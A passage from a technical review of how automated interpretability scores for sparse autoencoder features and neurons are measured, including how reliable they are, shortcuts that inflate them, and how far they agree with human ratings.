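The narrow description scores higher than the broad one on the full collection, but in the detection test the broad description scores higher and ties with the correct one. Only 0.6% of the passages that don't activate the feature contain "stop", so a random sample of 20 contains no such passage about 89% of the time, and the test misses the broad description's mistake. Simulation has the same weakness in practice, because researchers usually run it on a mix of top-activating and random passages instead of the full collection.

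Fuzzing doesn't catch the mistake either. EleutherAI made its wrong items by marking random other words in passages that activate the feature, and these are easy to rule out using the description "stop". A better test would include passages that activate similar features, such as a feature for "stop" in other contexts. EleutherAI tried this but had not yet dealt with the problem that similar features often activate together.

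People would see the same items. A person who believed the feature responded to every "stop" would get a nearly perfect score, so high human accuracy on such a test would be weak evidence of understanding.

### What people made of the early scores

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 described neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, then simulated the neurons from its own descriptions. A team member noticed that the descriptions tended to be too broad. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the team scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, reached 0.8 or more. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those people wrote.

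The team worried that a description might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations in ways people couldn't follow, so it asked contractors to evaluate descriptions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on this research, reports that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This supports using the score to choose between descriptions, but it doesn't show that neurons with higher scores are easier to understand, because people were comparing descriptions rather than neurons.

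The scores also fell steeply as the model under study grew. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. Greater superposition in larger models could also explain the drop, or their neurons might respond to patterns that a person could put into words but GPT-4 could not. We can't tell from the contractors' preferences which explanation is right, so the trend is evidence about how well GPT-4 explains larger models, but not yet about how well people would.

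EleutherAI later found that SAE features from Llama-3 8B scored lower than those from GPT-2, but model size was not the only difference between the two. The Llama SAE also had a smaller dictionary relative to the layer it described. EleutherAI lists this as a possible cause of the lower scores, and also suggests that the Llama features may need more complex descriptions.

EleutherAI's human comparison was small. One team member described 35 GPT-2 features, while language models described 350. The human and machine descriptions were similar, but EleutherAI cautions that people don't always write to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, and that descriptions people find good may need a different measure.

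Descriptions with high scores can also be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether GPT-2 XL neurons were active on all inputs that fitted GPT-4's descriptions and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

Low scores can also be misleading, because simulation, detection and fuzzing test only what activates a feature, and some features are easy to understand from their effect on the output. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that is active on punctuation and assorted function words, with no visible pattern, but makes "she" and "her" more likely. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature that makes words about reputation more likely but has a detection score of only 0.6.

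### Finding the odd passage out

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores features without using descriptions. It adapts the word intrusion task from topic models to whole passages. A rater sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The rater has to find the fifth, so guessing is right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the share of these sets that the rater gets right.

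People and language models can do the same task, which makes the comparison more direct than in earlier work. The features came from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the feature most strongly. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

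Across the 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy. If the features were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.76 to 0.91, well above the invented study's threshold of 0.5. Paulo and Belrose note that this agreement is higher than in earlier work on SAE scores, where people did a slightly different task from the language model.

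The correlation is also close to the highest possible with so few items per feature. People answered between 10 and 20 items for most features. If their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 across features, which roughly fits the published figures, the noise ceiling with 15 items per feature would be about 0.90.

The choice of language model matters, though. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its Pearson correlation with people was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for Claude.

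The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They couldn't see how strongly the passages activated the feature, and they mixed the features so that few consecutive items came from the same one. But they knew what they hoped to find. They could also remember earlier items about a feature, which the language model couldn't. This may partly explain why people mostly did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose offer a more encouraging explanation, that language models weren't finding convoluted patterns people would miss.

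Two people also answered three to five items on each of 40 features, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. This is surprisingly high, because two people who answered different sets of four items per feature would be expected to reach only about 0.53, given the same spread between features. These two probably saw the same items and found the same ones easy. The correlation therefore shows that two people answer the same questions similarly, but it doesn't show that a few questions are enough to measure a feature well.

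Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that takes less compute. Its formula is close to that of the Machine Interpretability Score, but it uses a small text model instead of the image-similarity function. Its correlation with human judgments was only 0.48, compared with 0.80 for the vision score. They suspect that the text model compares the passages' general subject rather than the particular words that activate the feature.

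### How much the pipeline contributes

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change details that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, one at a time.

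The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it. A value of 1 means each feature kept its score.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
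| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing a new random sample from the same collection of text changed the features' ranking almost completely, though it should have made little difference. Switching to a different collection can reasonably change a score, because a feature for programming terms will look different in encyclopedia articles.

Noise between draws limits how well such scores can agree with people, just as noisy ratings do. For detection on Pythia, with a reliability of 0.18 between draws, the limit is √0.18 ≈ 0.42, even if the human ratings were perfect. A detection score from one such draw would therefore miss the invented study's threshold of 0.5. Averaging ten draws would raise the limit to about 0.83.

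A score that is useless for ranking features may still be good enough for comparing whole SAEs, because chance errors in individual features largely cancel in an average. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Average simulation scores were less stable, ranging from 0.567 to 0.705. Averaging over more features wouldn't remove these shifts between collections, so it isn't safe to compare averages from papers that used different collections.

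van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE. On Pythia, the type accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores, while the random draw alone accounted for 59%. They conclude that published differences between SAEs may reflect the pipelines and not the SAEs. That is a fair warning, but the small share for SAE type isn't itself a fault in the scores. The three types may simply be about equally clear, as people found for the three types in *Jumping Ahead*. Without human ratings of the same SAEs, nobody can tell an insensitive score from a correct one.

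### High scores without reading the description

A scorer may also do well for the wrong reason. Chen tested whether a simple rule could pass fuzzing without using the feature's description. The items came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores.

Each passage in these items has 17 tokens. In 91% of the passages that activate the feature, the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, because the software cuts the passage around that token. The software almost never marks the ninth token in the other passages. A rule that ignores the descriptions and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features from GPT-2 small. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

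Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code, and the rule's exact score depends on that reconstruction. If the marks were at random positions in the passages that don't activate the feature, the rule would score 0.880, still above the language models. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969.

Simulation has a comparable problem. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 had no access to the order, so it couldn't have used this rule, but its score is too low to show that it located the right words within a passage.

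Chen found little sign that the shortcuts change which features look best. In a preregistered test on 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages cut at random places. In the fuzzing items where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because there were only 16 such items per scorer.

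One simple control gives the scorer another feature's description. When Chen shuffled the descriptions, Jev's average correlation on passages cut at random places fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so Jev was using the descriptions. Human studies need the same control, because a person who does hundreds of fuzzing items could easily notice that the right word is always in the middle.

People may be able to find the odd passage out without understanding the feature. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the active words in four passages and random words in the fifth. If a feature is usually active on several adjacent words, people can identify the fifth passage by its scattered highlights. People scored below 30% on some features, so this shortcut doesn't always help, but the study has no control to measure how often it does.

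### Measures that compare whole SAEs

Researchers who develop new SAEs often rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of automatic measures. Chanin (2026) ran these measures five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The table shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

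| Measure | What it tests | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | Whether five features are enough to recognise a concept such as a profession | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Description score | Whether a language model can predict a feature from its description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting ten features removes a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
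| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting 50 features harms one classifier but spares others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The description score does well here, although van der Ben and colleagues found almost no stable ranking of single features when they repeated the scoring with new random draws. The two results are compatible because Chanin's figure is an average over many features.

A measure can be repeatable without being informative. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in only one setting, three times each, and found that seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four. The description score isn't one of the seven; four of them assess how well an SAE reconstructs the original activations, and two are versions of sae-probes. The measures broadly agreed on the order of very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

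The two measures based on deleting features have a more basic fault. When Chanin deleted 500 features instead of 10 or 50, both scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one.

Chanin also tested some measures on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, where a program can check how many of them an SAE has found. The description score, the SAEBench measure closest to human understanding, could not be tested this way because artificial activations come with no text to describe. Even if it could, known features would only show whether an SAE's features are correct, not how clear they are to people.

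An ordinary average of feature scores gives a feature that is almost never active as much weight as one that supplies a large share of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares had lower automatic interpretability scores than the rest.

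Human ratings give some reason for caution about this finding. Marks and colleagues found that people rated features from task circuits as clearer than random features. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Marks and colleagues chose features by their effect on the model's answers, while Zhang and Wang measured the size of the features' activations. But Zhang and Wang's judgments came from a language model. A human study that sampled features at several levels of activation share would show whether their result holds when people do the judging.

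### Trained models and random ones

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same test that the invented study runs on its untrained copies. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models of many sizes with random ones, in several ways, and trained SAEs on the resulting models. In many of these settings, the SAEs' description scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models.

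A likely reason is that a transformer with random weights still receives a different input for each word, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" will then be accurate. People would probably find that feature clear too, as with the colour detectors in an untrained ResNet-50, even though the model has learned nothing.

When models of different sizes are compared, a large model's high average score could come largely from features that a copy with random weights would also have. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and measuring how abstract features are. They consider the usual scores useful but insufficient.

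*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) builds such a comparison into a score, but for image models and with random SAEs instead of random networks. It uses photographs that people had already labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, a program looks for a small set of features of which at least one is active when the attribute is present and none is active otherwise. The program scores the match by F1, which combines precision and recall.

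A larger dictionary gives the program more features to choose from, so even an untrained SAE matches better when it is larger. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they tested, only the matching score and this response to changes reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. As dictionaries grew, the matches improved but the response to changes tended to get worse, so the best dictionary size can depend on the measure.

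The human labels in this study describe the photographs, and nobody judged the features themselves. A good match shows that a feature coincides with a concept people use, but not that someone looking at the feature's examples would recognise the concept.

### What people have compared

The table sets out the human evidence for the scores in this section.

| Score | Human comparison | Raters | Items compared |
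|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | People preferred descriptions with higher scores | Contractors | Descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 |
| Detection and fuzzing | A person's descriptions scored much like a language model's | One member of the team, not blind | 35 features from GPT-2 |
| Odd passage out, by a language model | Correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy | The researchers, blind only to activation strength | 56 features from one model |
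| Odd passage out, by text similarity | Correlation of 0.48 with people's accuracy | The same researchers | The same features |
| SAEBench measures, in Chanin's audit | None | None | Different SAEs and stages of training |
| Matching to labelled attributes | Existing labels for photographs | People who labelled pictures, not features | SAEs for two image models |

The odd-one-out score has the most direct evidence that it can rank features within a model. The two-researcher study by Liu and colleagues had better blinding, but it tested a different score, and its main experiments also used a single language model. None of these comparisons had people judge features from language models of different sizes to test whether a score ranks the models correctly.

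*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* came closer in one respect, since its blinded raters judged features from two sizes of model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. But the study compared types of SAE, not model sizes. The two models also come from different families and had mostly separate sets of ratings, so any difference between them could have many causes besides size.

The missing comparison would be practical with the odd-one-out task. Pythia comes in at least eight sizes, all trained on the same text. Researchers could take 60 features from each model and 60 from a random copy of it, mix all 960, and give people 15 items on each feature. At 20 seconds per item, that is 80 hours of work, or about 13 hours for each of six raters. If features vary as much as they do in SmolLM2, the difference between two models' average accuracies would have a standard error of about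 5 percentage points. A rank correlation of 0.74 between the score and the human results would be significant in an exact test with eight models, but not with four.
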